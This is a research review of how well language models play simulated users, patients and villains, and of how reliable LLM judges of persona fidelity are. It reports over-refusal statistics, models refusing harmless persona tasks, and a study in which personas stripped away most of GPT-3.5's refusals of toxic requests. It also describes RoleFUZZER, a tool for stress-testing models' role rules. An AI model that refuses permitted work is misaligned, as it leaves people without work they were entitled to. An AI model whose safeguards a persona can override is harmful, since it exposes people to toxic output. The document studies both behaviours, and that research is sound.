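An assistant that practises on agreeable simulated users may learn habits that don't help with real ones. Suh and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, each with a different simulated user. The scoring rubric and judges were the same for every copy. One simulator was a chat model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to OpenAI's models.

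They then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained on the role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained original, so the training made no detectable difference. The assistant trained on the imitator of real users won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained on the role-player.

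The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that same simulator. With the simulator that imitates real users, it scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator. The role-playing simulator had already been instructed to be vague and avoid effort, so a general request to be less helpful was not enough.

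Suh and colleagues also tried a role-player that began with a real user's first message and then followed one of several randomly chosen behaviours, including impatience, careless typing and going off topic. On a benchmark of real requests, the resulting assistant beat the original 61.3% of the time. But a version with real first messages and no added behaviours did nearly as well, at 59.9%, and the assistant trained on real users' messages reached 68.4%. Because impatience was only one of the behaviours, these figures are weak evidence of its separate effect. They also don't show that niceness was the role-players' main fault, because the imitator differed from them in wording, typing and much else.

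Even crudely simulated impatience may be useful. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant trained on simulated users who lost patience according to a simple rule, and some of what it learned carried over to real people. But people answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, which the rule did not predict. One proposed explanation is that they stopped once they felt they had said enough.

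### A nice default is different from a failed instruction

If a prompt says only that the customer wants to return an air purifier, a simulated customer who thanks the agent at every turn is still following the prompt. The behaviour is a fault only because real customers do it less, and a researcher needs data from real customers to see that. If the prompt says that the customer is furious and has no time, the same thanks are a failure to play the persona, which a researcher can notice without such data. PatientSim tested the second kind of failure, while most of the customer studies tested the first.

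Four models appear in both PatientSim and Zhou and colleagues' study, so their results can be compared. A model can do well in one study and badly in the other.

| Model | Distrust when told to show it (1 to 4) | Likeness to people's reactions to errors (0 to 100) | Overall likeness to people (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.00 | 43.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 61.6 | 64.6 |
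| GPT-4o mini | 2.76 | 73.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.88 | 74.8 | 69.5 |

The two models that played distrustful patients perfectly were the less realistic customers. Four models are too few to show a trend, and a model's likeness score drops whether it shows a behaviour too rarely or too often. But the table gives no reason to think that a model can't play someone unpleasant just because it is pleasant by default.

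When researchers asked for more difficult customers, the results were mixed. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors, among other things. On 50 tasks, its rate of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, still well above the 11% for humans. Its rate of emotional words fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, although rates this low amount to a few messages. Overall, it became less like real people, partly because it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as they did.

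A better prompt can achieve more. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) searched for persona prompts and lowered the politeness rate from 0.50 to 0.14, compared with 0.15 for people. The average message fell from 54.6 words to 11.4, compared with 9.2 for people. Chen's paragraph of instructions also restored most of the missing resistance among non-buyers. Instructions therefore seem able to override much of the models' default niceness, at least for politeness, brevity and loss of interest. Sustained distrust or hostility may be harder to produce, and these experiments did not measure it.

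Training against harm is an unlikely explanation for the gap in the customer studies, because the missing behaviour is so mild. Telling a salesman "No need" is harmless, and a model has no obvious reason to refuse to write it. Such training could still matter for openly hostile characters. Chen blames instruction tuning, which rewards a model for being engaged and helpful, but did not compare models with and without it.

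Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the helpful default inside Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on the same conversations as the user and as the assistant, and took the average difference in its internal activations. The resulting "user" direction pointed modestly away from most assistant-like traits, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative, but slightly toward being patient.

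Jeong and colleagues then pushed the model's activations along this direction while it read real conversations and predicted when the user would give up. It predicted an early exit in 66.8% of them, up from 48.4%, but it didn't pick the right moment more than 5.9% of the time at any strength. This fits the idea that a model's assistant habits carry over when it takes the user's role, but the experiment can't show which stage of training produced those habits.

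### Some 2026 models argue more than people do

Simulated users are no longer agreeable by default in every respect. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) had models write the user's next message in real conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time after either. On a smaller set of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after half of the challenges, while Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back somewhat less than people did.

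Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was wrong. When the assistant endorsed a user's belief that a second model judged false, Luna objected 58.1% of the time and real users objected 12.2% of the time. In one conversation, the user believed that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the reasoning. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken.

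The model that judged which claims were false is from the same family as Luna, so the two may share some errors. Still, this kind of pushback looks more like a knowledgeable assistant correcting false claims than a stubborn person. It would not help much in playing a distrustful patient, who has to doubt the doctor when the doctor is right.

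## How is persona fidelity measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Most published scores for persona fidelity come from an LLM judge. These judges agree closely with people about whether a model refused and, in some studies, about the overall quality of role-play. They are less reliable at judging whether a difficult patient seems real. In PatientSim, no human checked the judge's scores for the models that played distrust worst.

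### Scoring with a rubric

The simplest method, used in PatientSim, is to have a judge rate a finished conversation against a written rubric. Kyung and colleagues had their judge score one criterion at a time and explained to it what each score meant. They also had it write a short reason before each score and instructed it to ignore anything outside the rubric.

This method takes little effort and works for any persona that someone can describe, but it reduces a whole conversation to one number. Even a score of 4 may largely reflect tone, as with PatientSim's distrustful patients. A score of 2 could mean that the patient was too friendly, too hostile, or distrustful only at the start.

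### Deducting points for mistakes

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, introduced Moral RolePlay, a benchmark of 800 fictional characters ranging from heroes to villains. LLM raters look for speech, actions and thoughts that contradict a character's traits, and give each mistake a severity from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The character's score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

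where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the largest single one, and $T$ is the number of turns in which the character speaks. Suppose a villain speaks four times and makes one mistake of severity 3 and two of severity 1. Then $D=5$, $D_m=3$ and $T=4$, so the score is $5-2.5-0.3+0.6=2.8$. Five mistakes of severity 1 would give the same $D$ but a score of 3.0, because the $D_m$ term adds a penalty for serious lapses.

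Yi and colleagues added the bonus for turns because a longer dialogue has more room for mistakes. Each turn adds 0.15 to the score, which offsets 0.3 points of severity. If a character's mistakes add more than 0.3 points of severity per turn, its score still falls as it talks more. If two characters make the same mistakes, the one with fewer turns gets the lower score.

If two impatient customers each make one mistake of severity 2, the one who leaves after two turns scores 4.1 and the one who stays for eight scores 5.0. If the persona should have left early, the formula gives the better performance the lower score. This may matter little for scenes from novels, but it would make the formula a poor way to score patients and customers.

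The list of deductions is more informative than the total, $D$. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 played two scheming fantasy villains, Maeve and Erawan, and the rater deducted 16 points, nine for giving away secrets the villains would have kept and seven for snarling, rage and physical aggression. The total doesn't show that the villains were both too open and too aggressive.

Yi and colleagues do not report checking the LLM raters against human raters. The raters also relied on trait and moral-level labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, had assigned to the characters. A wrong label could lower a model's score for a good performance.

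### Did clinicians confirm PatientSim's scores?

Clinicians confirmed the scores only for the best open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Kyung and colleagues recruited four general practitioners, who each talked with 27 patients simulated by that model, for about 10 to 15 minutes per patient. Their ratings averaged 3.89 out of 4 across six criteria, one of which was usefulness for teaching.

A live conversation is a harder test than a transcript, because a clinician can press a patient who dodges a question. However, the clinicians could see the persona description, so they did not have to recognise the personality unprompted.

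The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the same conversations. Kyung and colleagues compared its ratings with the clinicians' using two statistics, Gwet's AC1 and AC2.

| Criterion | AC1 | AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 0.897 | 0.957 |
| Language | 0.347 | 0.818 |
| Recall | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| Confusion | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Realism | 0.321 | 0.884 |

AC1 measures exact agreement, corrected for chance:

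$$AC_1=\frac{p_a-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k).$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of conversations that both raters rated the same, $K$ is the number of possible ratings, and $\pi_k$ is the share of conversations given rating $k$, averaged over the two raters. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. AC2 also gives partial credit when ratings are close, so 3 versus 4 counts as a much smaller disagreement than 1 versus 4. The realism figures therefore suggest that the judge and the clinicians often gave different ratings, but usually neighbouring ones.

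The high agreement on personality is weak evidence that the judge can recognise a bad performance. Suppose a clinician and a judge rate 100 conversations, and both give 90 of them a 4. Of the other ten, the clinician gives five a 3 and the judge gives the remaining five a 3, with a 4 from the other rater each time. Then $p_a$ is 0.90, $p_e$ is about 0.03, and AC1 is about 0.90, almost exactly the published figure, even though the two never agree on which conversations were weaker. Cohen's kappa would be about −0.05, because its estimate of chance agreement is far higher when nearly all ratings are the same.

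The real ratings were probably about as lopsided. The clinicians' average was 3.89, and in the automatic test the judge gave Llama 3.3's patients 3.92 for personality. With so few poor performances in the sample, the statistics mostly show that both the judge and the clinicians rated these patients highly.

Jang and colleagues measured this problem directly in DischargeBench, the simulated hospital-discharge test, although they rated the educator's conversations and not the patient's persona. The raters agreed that the conversations were generally good but hardly agreed on which were better. Agreement on conversation quality, measured by AC2, was 0.82 between the judge and physicians and 0.87 between two physicians. But the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were only 0.28 and 0.21, respectively.

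Gemini also rated its own patients. Models sometimes favour their own output, but there is no obvious sign of that here, since Gemini gave three other models higher overall averages than itself. Kyung and colleagues had chosen it over GPT-4o mainly because it was better at spotting statements that went beyond the patient's record. That skill is useful for checking facts, but it is little evidence that Gemini can judge distrust.

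The bigger gap is that clinicians never saw the simulated patients that failed, so all five low distrust scores come from the judge alone. The failures are probably real, because the same judge gave the same models full or nearly full marks for anxious and cheerful patients. But if the judge scores distrust by open hostility, it could mark down a patient whose distrust is quiet.

One clinician could check all the distrustful conversations from the five weak models in under nine hours. Each model had 17, for a total of 85, and clinicians in another part of the study took about six minutes to review a conversation.

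The clinicians reported only five of the 108 patients as disappointing. Four of the five had basic English, and three of those also had low recall. The clinicians mostly described them as unnatural or inconsistent, and Kyung and colleagues think the clinicians mistook memory lapses for inconsistency. A model can therefore lose marks for playing a forgetful patient as instructed.

In the follow-up feedback, one comment was that some simulated patients were "excessively irritable and impatient to the point of disrupting the interview", and that real patients would probably have left. Llama 3.3's impatient patients averaged about 19 turns with the clinicians, compared with 21 for neutral patients. But another comment was that an impatient patient had been upsettingly similar to a real one from the day before.

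### When experts and judges disagree

An older study, *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024), gives the clearest reason to worry about LLM judges. It simulated therapy patients by giving GPT-4 a detailed account of a patient's beliefs, emotions and habits, along with a conversational style such as upset or reserved. In the comparison condition, GPT-4 received only a general description of a patient with depression or anxiety.

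Twenty mental health experts talked with both the detailed patient and the plain GPT-4 patient. They found the detailed patient more realistic, by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They found the plain GPT-4 patient too forthcoming, and one expert said that talking to it was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist".

GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B also rated the transcripts, and both ranked the two patients in the opposite order from the experts. The experts rated the detailed patient 4.10 out of 5 for overall fidelity, while GPT-4 gave it 3.53 and Llama 3 gave it 3.06. GPT-4 had written both patients' lines, so a simple preference for its own output cannot explain the order. A more likely explanation is that the models wrongly scored a clear, forthcoming account of symptoms as realistic. That bias would hide the gap that researchers are trying to measure.

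GPT-4 did much better at identifying the facts about the patient being portrayed. It picked out the patient's actual situation, coping strategies and behaviour from four wrong alternatives with 84% to 97% accuracy, and it identified core beliefs about as well as the experts did. Evidently, a model can recognise what a patient believes without being able to judge whether a real patient would say it that way.

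Those judges are now old, and later results are mixed. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's scores for role-playing agents correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), three LLM judges agreed only moderately on role-play (kappa of 0.47), but averaging their scores gave a ranking of performances similar to people's.

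Agreement also depends on what is being rated. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a judge and one of the paper's authors agreed almost perfectly on refusals (a kappa of 0.96) but only moderately on the quality of responses to role-specific instructions (0.44). Refusal counts are therefore fairly trustworthy, but they don't measure over-cooperation.

Language-model judges can disagree with people even when the people agree with each other. In *CPO* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 picked the better of two role-play dialogues. When all five human annotators agreed, it chose the dialogue they preferred 73.9% of the time, and it did worse when they were divided.

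*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the more basic skill of identifying who is speaking. Models read a two-turn exchange from a novel, screenplay or video and chose which of several characters had spoken the second turn. The best model, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The models tended to rely on surface cues such as speaking style.

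This result overstates the weakness of judges, because Zhou, Zhang and colleagues kept only cases where another model, Qwen-max, had given the right character a probability of 50% or less, which cut about 110,000 cases to 28,565. A judge of persona fidelity is also told who is speaking. Still, a judge that relies on speaking style might well give full marks to a patient who sounds suspicious but answers every question.

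LLM judges can also agree well with humans overall but miss a particular behaviour. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested models playing doctors in simulated emergency consultations. A panel of three LLM judges agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on whether the doctor gave in to the patient. But one clinician labelled five of the 95 conversations as avoidance and the other labelled ten, while the panel labelled none. LLM judges could similarly miss a distrustful patient's evasions.

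*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five LLM judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately. For difficult personas, that would mean checking the judge's scores for distrust, for impatience and for low recall, using bad performances as well as good ones.

### Measuring emotions directly

*EmoCharacter* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a script instead of using an LLM judge. It used scenes from the sitcom *Friends* in which people had labelled the emotion of each line as joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, sadness or neutral. A model playing one of the main characters received the conversation so far, wrote that character's next line and named its emotion.

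The main score, emotional consistency, measures how well the model's emotions match those in the script. A wrong emotion gets partial credit if it is close to the right one in pleasantness, intensity and dominance. Feng and colleagues also calculated a strict lower bound that counts only exact matches, and an upper bound that accepts any emotion of the same broad kind (positive, neutral or negative). They then located the main score between the two:

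$$REC=\frac{EC-EC_{\text{low}}}{EC_{\text{upp}}-EC_{\text{low}}}.$$

In short dialogues, GPT-4o with the RoleLLM role-playing prompt had a main score of 0.422, between a lower bound of 0.312 and an upper bound of 0.489, which gives an REC of 0.62. An REC near 1 would mean that the main score was close to the upper bound and that the model mostly erred by choosing the wrong broad kind of emotion. GPT-4o had a higher main score, 0.484, without any information about the character.

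Two further metrics from Feng and colleagues are based on how often each character moves from one emotion to another, such as from anger to neutral. The first measures how far the model's pattern is from the original character's, with 0 meaning they are identical. The second, relative character divergence, measures how much the characters differ from each other when the model plays them, minus how much they differ in the script. It is positive if the model exaggerates their differences and negative if it makes them too alike. In short dialogues, GPT-4o scored −0.26 on this second metric without character information and +2.80 with the RoleLLM prompt.

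That positive figure does not mean that the characters were too emotional or too hostile, because a model can make its characters too different from one another while leaving out most of their anger. When Feng and colleagues examined GPT-3.5 playing Joey, they found mostly neutral lines, joy and surprise, and few negative emotions.

These metrics also have limits when the model plays a difficult patient. The model labels its own emotion, so it could report anger while writing a polite line. The script allows only one correct emotion at each point, even where a real person might react in several ways. The seven labels don't include distrust or forgetfulness.

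### Too little distrust or too much

Under-acting and over-acting a trait both lower a fidelity score, but they need opposite corrections. Prompting for more hostility would improve the portrayal of a simulated patient who is too trusting, but worsen that of one who is already too irritable.

Scores that compare models with people don't always show the direction of the difference. The similarity score that Zhou, Sun and colleagues used for simulated customers gives 67 out of 100 both to a model that is polite twice as often as people and to one that is polite half as often. Chen's measure for sales chats subtracts the real customer's willingness from the simulated customer's, so it shows which of the two is more willing.

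Persona tests could use a similar signed error,

$$e=s-t,$$

where $t$ is how strongly the persona should show a trait in a given situation and $s$ is how strongly the model shows it. Suppose the right level of irritability is 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A patient at 0 has an error of −2, and a patient at 4 has an error of +2. A model that produces equal numbers of each has an average error of zero, although it is wrong by two points every time. Researchers would therefore need to report the average size of the error as well as its average direction.

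They would also need a separate error measure for each behaviour. The patient who complains about the question and then lists every medicine might have the right tone but withhold far too little. Maeve and Erawan were too aggressive and too open in the same scene. For an impatient patient, willingness to leave should be a third behaviour, since a patient can sound furious and still sit through every question.

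Setting the target $t$ is the difficult part. For customer personas, researchers can use records of real conversations. The hospital records behind PatientSim and DischargeBench don't include transcripts of what patients said to their doctors, so clinicians could set the target from experience instead, preferably before seeing how any model performs.

### A faithful performance can be unrealistic

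Matching a description is different from behaving like a real person. One expert in the Patient-Ψ study wanted the simulated patients to use more explicit emotion words to convey their feelings in text. Another, who works with people in prison, said they tend not to use such words at all. Adding these words could make a simulated patient match its profile more clearly but resemble people in prison less. Wang and colleagues call this a possible trade-off between accuracy and fidelity, where "fidelity" means likeness to real patients.

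*DIPSY* (2026), a benchmark of psychiatric interviews, scores the two qualities separately. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 5, came from a different model family than the simulated patients, to reduce any bias toward output from its own family.

| Model playing the patient | Realism of the conversation (1 to 5) | Fidelity to the profile (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.89 | 4.73 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 4.67 | 4.89 |

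The differences are small and all the scores are near the top of the scale, so they are only modest evidence that one model is better than the other at either task. But each model scored higher on one of the tasks, so a benchmark that reported only one score would have a different winner depending on which score it was.

A blind test would help to separate realism from fidelity for difficult personas. Clinicians could talk with a simulated patient without seeing its description, rate how real it seemed, and then pick its persona from a list. If they recognised the distrust but found the patient unreal, the model was probably overplaying it. If they found the patient real but picked a neutral persona, the distrust was probably too weak.

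## Does training against harm explain the gap?

Training against harm probably explains only a small part of the gap. It may explain why some models step out of a menacing role, but it is a weaker explanation for why a model playing a distrustful patient politely answers every question. At least one model that almost never refuses plays that patient badly, and models often write open hostility better than scheming.

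### How a penalty on hostility could reach into a role

If few of the comparisons used in harmlessness training come from role-play, the reward model may learn to give hostile text low scores in any context. Preference tuning then makes such text less likely everywhere, including in the lines of a character who is meant to be hostile.

Suppose that, before tuning, a persona prompt makes a contemptuous reply ten times as likely as a polite one, and that without the prompt the polite reply is ten times as likely as the contemptuous one. The reward model scores the polite reply three points higher in both cases, and $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 1. Tuning then multiplies the odds of the polite reply by $e^3$, or about 20. The polite reply becomes about twice as likely as the contemptuous one with the prompt, and about 200 times as likely without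 it. The prompt still changes the odds by a factor of 100, as it did before tuning, but the character is now polite most of the time.

This is the best argument for blaming harmlessness training, because it predicts that the model will stay in character and be too nice. But it assumes that the reward model penalises contempt equally in every context. A reward model takes the persona prompt as input along with the reply, so developers can train it to score contempt higher when it suits the character, if they include enough role-play in the comparisons.

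Training of this kind could spoil a performance by three routes:

- **Refusal:** the model declines to play a patient who insults the doctor.
- **Softening:** the patient "just wonders" whether a question is necessary and then answers it.
- **Leaving the role to reassure:** the model plays the patient for a while, then adds in its own voice that doctors deserve trust.

As well as softening, a count of refusals may miss a model that leaves the role late in a conversation.

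### The paper behind PatientSim's suggestion

Kyung and colleagues suggested that safety measures might limit role-play. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) is the only paper they cited for this, and its results are mostly evidence against it.

In March 2023, Deshpande and colleagues gave 90 personas to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model ChatGPT used at the time, and collected more than half a million outputs. An automatic tool scored each output's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured how often the model responded to requests for toxic remarks instead of declining.

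With no persona, the model responded to 13% of such requests, and its average toxicity was 0.11. As "a bad person", it responded to 96%, and its toxicity was 0.62. The persona removed nearly all of the refusals. The model's toxicity also varied with the character. Dictator personas averaged 0.40 and businesspeople 0.15, and across personas toxicity correlated at 0.7 with how "bad" an earlier OpenAI model rated the person.

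The paper partly supports the idea that safety habits carry over into roles, since the model still declined 62% of the requests when playing "a normal person". But Deshpande and colleagues concluded that safety training was too brittle to hold once a model had a persona, which is nearly the opposite of the concern that it holds too well.

These results also concern toxicity, which is different from persona fidelity. A "bad person" who insults whole countries on request may be a crude portrayal, and playing a distrustful patient takes far less hostility. The model tested is also more than three years old, and developers may since have made safety training harder for a persona to override. The results don't support the safety explanation for the models in PatientSim, but for these reasons they can't rule it out either.

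### Refusal rates in role-play

Later measurements suggest that refusals under a persona depend heavily on the model. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 open-weight chat models personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, then asked them to classify texts. The tasks were harmless, so any refusal was a mistake.

When asked to take on a persona and rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time. The newer Llama 3.1 8B refused 6.1% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. In Google's Gemma models, refusals instead rose from 0.2% for the first Gemma 7B to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B hardly ever refused the same task without a persona, so in that model the persona triggered the refusals.

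Two of these models also played patients in PatientSim. Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 6.1% of the time, was mediocre at playing distrustful patients. Qwen2.5 7B was one of the two worst, though it refused only 0.2% of the time. The comparison is rough, because rating texts as a member of a demographic group is very different from being rude to a doctor. But a general tendency to refuse probably doesn't explain Qwen's failure.

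Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used a program that counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method would also misclassify some in-character replies from difficult characters, such as a distrustful patient who says "I cannot believe you're asking me that again".

In *Persistent Personas?*, models with a newly assigned persona answered more harmful queries than the same models without one, but they also refused more harmless queries, including some requests for information about public or fictional people. In conversations with a practical goal, the models often gave an explanation in the default assistant's style where they might otherwise have refused.

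*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) piloted seven models as simulators for risky conversations, including GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Two authors checked the dialogues for refusals, safety disclaimers and referrals to helplines. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it was the most coherent and rarely interrupted the conversation in these ways. The same model played distrust perfectly in PatientSim. This fits the safety explanation, but it equally fits Gemini 2.5 Flash simply being good at role-play, and the pilot gave no refusal rates.

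A model might also leave a role-play for reasons other than harm. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) reports that models given the option to end a conversation sometimes did so when a user asked them to play a role or to switch between several, even when the user was not trying to get around their safety training. But leaving without a refusal was rare, at under 2% for most models across the whole benchmark.

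### Stepping out of a menacing role

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether a model softens its character and whether it leaves the role. The software searches for kinds of user behaviour that lead a model to break the rules of its role. One role is Lord Malachar, an undead king in a fantasy game, who must stay threatening and contemptuous and never admit that he is in a game. However, he must ease off if the player gives a real-world safety signal, such as an agreed safeword.

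Three models each played Malachar in a campaign of 240 conversations of up to eight turns. GPT-5 mini played the user and judged the replies. The table gives the percentage of conversations with at least one clear breach of each rule.

| Model playing Malachar | Stopped being menacing | Left the character | Ignored a safety signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.5 | 4.0 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 19.7 | 62.4 |
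| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.0 | 73.0 | 3.8 |

The open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, usually stayed menacing, sometimes when they should have stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5 protected the player but often broke character. One rule prohibited threats that echo real-world hatred of particular groups. Qwen3 32B clearly violated it in 19.0% of conversations and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.5%.

Heavier safety training in Claude would produce this pattern, and Ghate and colleagues suggest it as a hypothesis. But the three models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

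The software is designed to find failures, and it spent much of each campaign on variations of scenarios that had already caused one. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as Malachar, it tried 42 variations on six such scenarios, and 86% of the variations caused the same breach again. The 73.0% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would leave a villain's role in ordinary play. The comparison between models is also rougher than it appears in the table, because the search adapted to each model.

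The categories also overlap, because a villain who abandons the role to give the player advice breaks both the rule on menace and the rule on staying in character. Some of Claude's 27.0% may therefore be exits rather than softening. Many of its exits came when players tried to pause the scene or step outside the game. Under the instructions, Malachar should stay lightly in character even then, but a model that steps out to check on the player is at least responding to the player's attempt to pause or leave.

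That behaviour would explain little about PatientSim. A doctor who asks a distrustful patient about medication gives no sign of distress, so nothing obvious would prompt the model playing the patient to break character and offer reassurance.

### How well do models play villains?

Ghate and colleagues base their hypothesis partly on Moral RolePlay, a benchmark by Yi and colleagues, who proposed that safety training stops models from playing antagonists convincingly. The benchmark results are the most substantial evidence offered for this idea.

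The benchmark has 800 characters drawn from 325 scenes, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels. Moral paragons are heroic and altruistic, while flawed-but-good characters mean well but may use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm, and villains actively seek to harm others or cause chaos. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

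The table shows the average fidelity score across models. It also shows how many of the 200 characters at each level had three of the benchmark's trait labels, which Yi and colleagues listed in an earlier version of the paper.

| Moral level | Fidelity | Manipulative | Selfish | Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | 135 | 100 | 41 |
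| Villains | 2.62 | 154 | 60 | 181 |

Fidelity falls at every step, but most of the drop is between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. The average penalty was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones.

Yi and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt wasn't responsible. Villains scored 2.61 when the prompt told the model that it was the character and 2.60 when it told the model to play the character. The researchers also compared seven models with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning lowered the average villain score only slightly, from 2.59 to 2.57, with three models improving and four getting worse.

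These checks make the decline more believable, but they don't show what caused it. Yi and colleagues tested only finished chat models and didn't compare them with base models or across stages of training. They also didn't report how often the models refused, so a low score for a villain could mean that the model declined the role, broke character or played it too gently. Villains are also rare in the stories the characters came from, which suggests another possible cause.

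### Do safer models play worse villains?

Yi and colleagues had no direct measure of safety training, so they relied on reputation. They describe Claude models as known for strong safety alignment and point to the models' low places on the villain leaderboard. Of 18 entries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 10th and Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the last two places, with scores of 2.41 and 2.33, and Yi and colleagues don't suggest that either had unusually heavy safety training.

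Qwen3-Max's last place may reflect its reasoning mode, since its leaderboard score matches the one it got with reasoning on. Without reasoning, it scored 2.48, the same as Claude Opus 4.1 and higher than DeepSeek-V3.

A low villain score may also mean that a model is bad at role-play in general. Subtracting each model's villain score from its score for moral paragons gives a fairer comparison, because a model that plays every role badly should not show an especially large drop. The paper gives the detailed scores needed for this comparison for the seven models tested with and without reasoning.

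| Model | Fall without reasoning | Fall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

This comparison supports the safety explanation somewhat more than the leaderboard does. The two Claude models fall by 0.72 on average, compared with 0.62 for the other five. But Grok 4 Fast falls slightly more than either Claude model when the two modes are averaged, and switching reasoning on or off changes the fall for several models by more than the 0.10 gap between the two groups. Even if the difference is real, all seven models fall by about half a point or more, so anything specific to Claude can explain only a small part of the decline.

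Yi and colleagues also note that a model's rank on Arena, a leaderboard of general chat ability, is a poor guide to how well it plays villains. GLM-4.6 ranked first for villains but tenth on Arena. They take this as a sign that harmless, helpful conversation may conflict with playing a villain, but it could also mean that acting and answering questions are different skills. To tell which, we would need to know whether Arena rank predicts how well models play heroes, which Yi and colleagues don't report.

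### Hostility may not be the hard part

The penalties for individual traits fit the safety explanation less well than the averages do. Training against harm should not teach a model to avoid loyalty, but in the earlier version of their paper, Yi and colleagues reported a higher penalty for "loyal" among moral paragons (3.43) than for "cruel" among villains (3.33). The penalty for "loyal" among villains was 3.74, although there were only 23 loyal villains.

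A loyal character may be hard to play because the model has to remember whom the character serves and what that person would want. Each character also has about six traits, so a trait's average may partly reflect the traits that usually accompany it. But the same is true of the penalties for "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52), which Yi and colleagues use as evidence that safety training is to blame.

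Some of the best-played villains were openly unpleasant. Francis Begbie, the violent and irritable bully in *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of only 1.29. Detta Walker of *The Dark Tower*, who is labelled violent, irritable, sarcastic, paranoid and cruel, had 1.39. The worst-played villain, John Beecham of *The Alienist*, had 3.88. He is violent, paranoid and cruel too, but also withdrawn and melancholy.

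These are extreme cases from a group of 200, and a few extreme scores will occur by chance. Begbie is also famous, so models may have read a lot about him. Still, if training had made irritability and aggression generally hard to write, he should have been one of the harder characters. Of the traits on this list, irritability is the most similar to a patient's impatience.

The trait counts support the same conclusion. Between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, the number of manipulative characters rises from 6 to 135, and fidelity falls by 0.43. Between egoists and villains, the number of cruel characters rises from 41 to 181, but fidelity falls by only 0.09. Fewer villains than egoists have the label "selfish", which may hide some of the effect of cruelty. Even so, the larger drop comes where manipulative characters become common, before most of the cruel ones appear.

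This reading makes Qwen's results easier to understand. Qwen3-Max came last on the villain leaderboard, while Qwen3 32B almost always stayed menacing as Lord Malachar. These are different models, so one may be better at playing villains, but the tests also measure different skills. Malachar has to sound threatening, whereas a villain in a novel may have to deceive someone over several turns.

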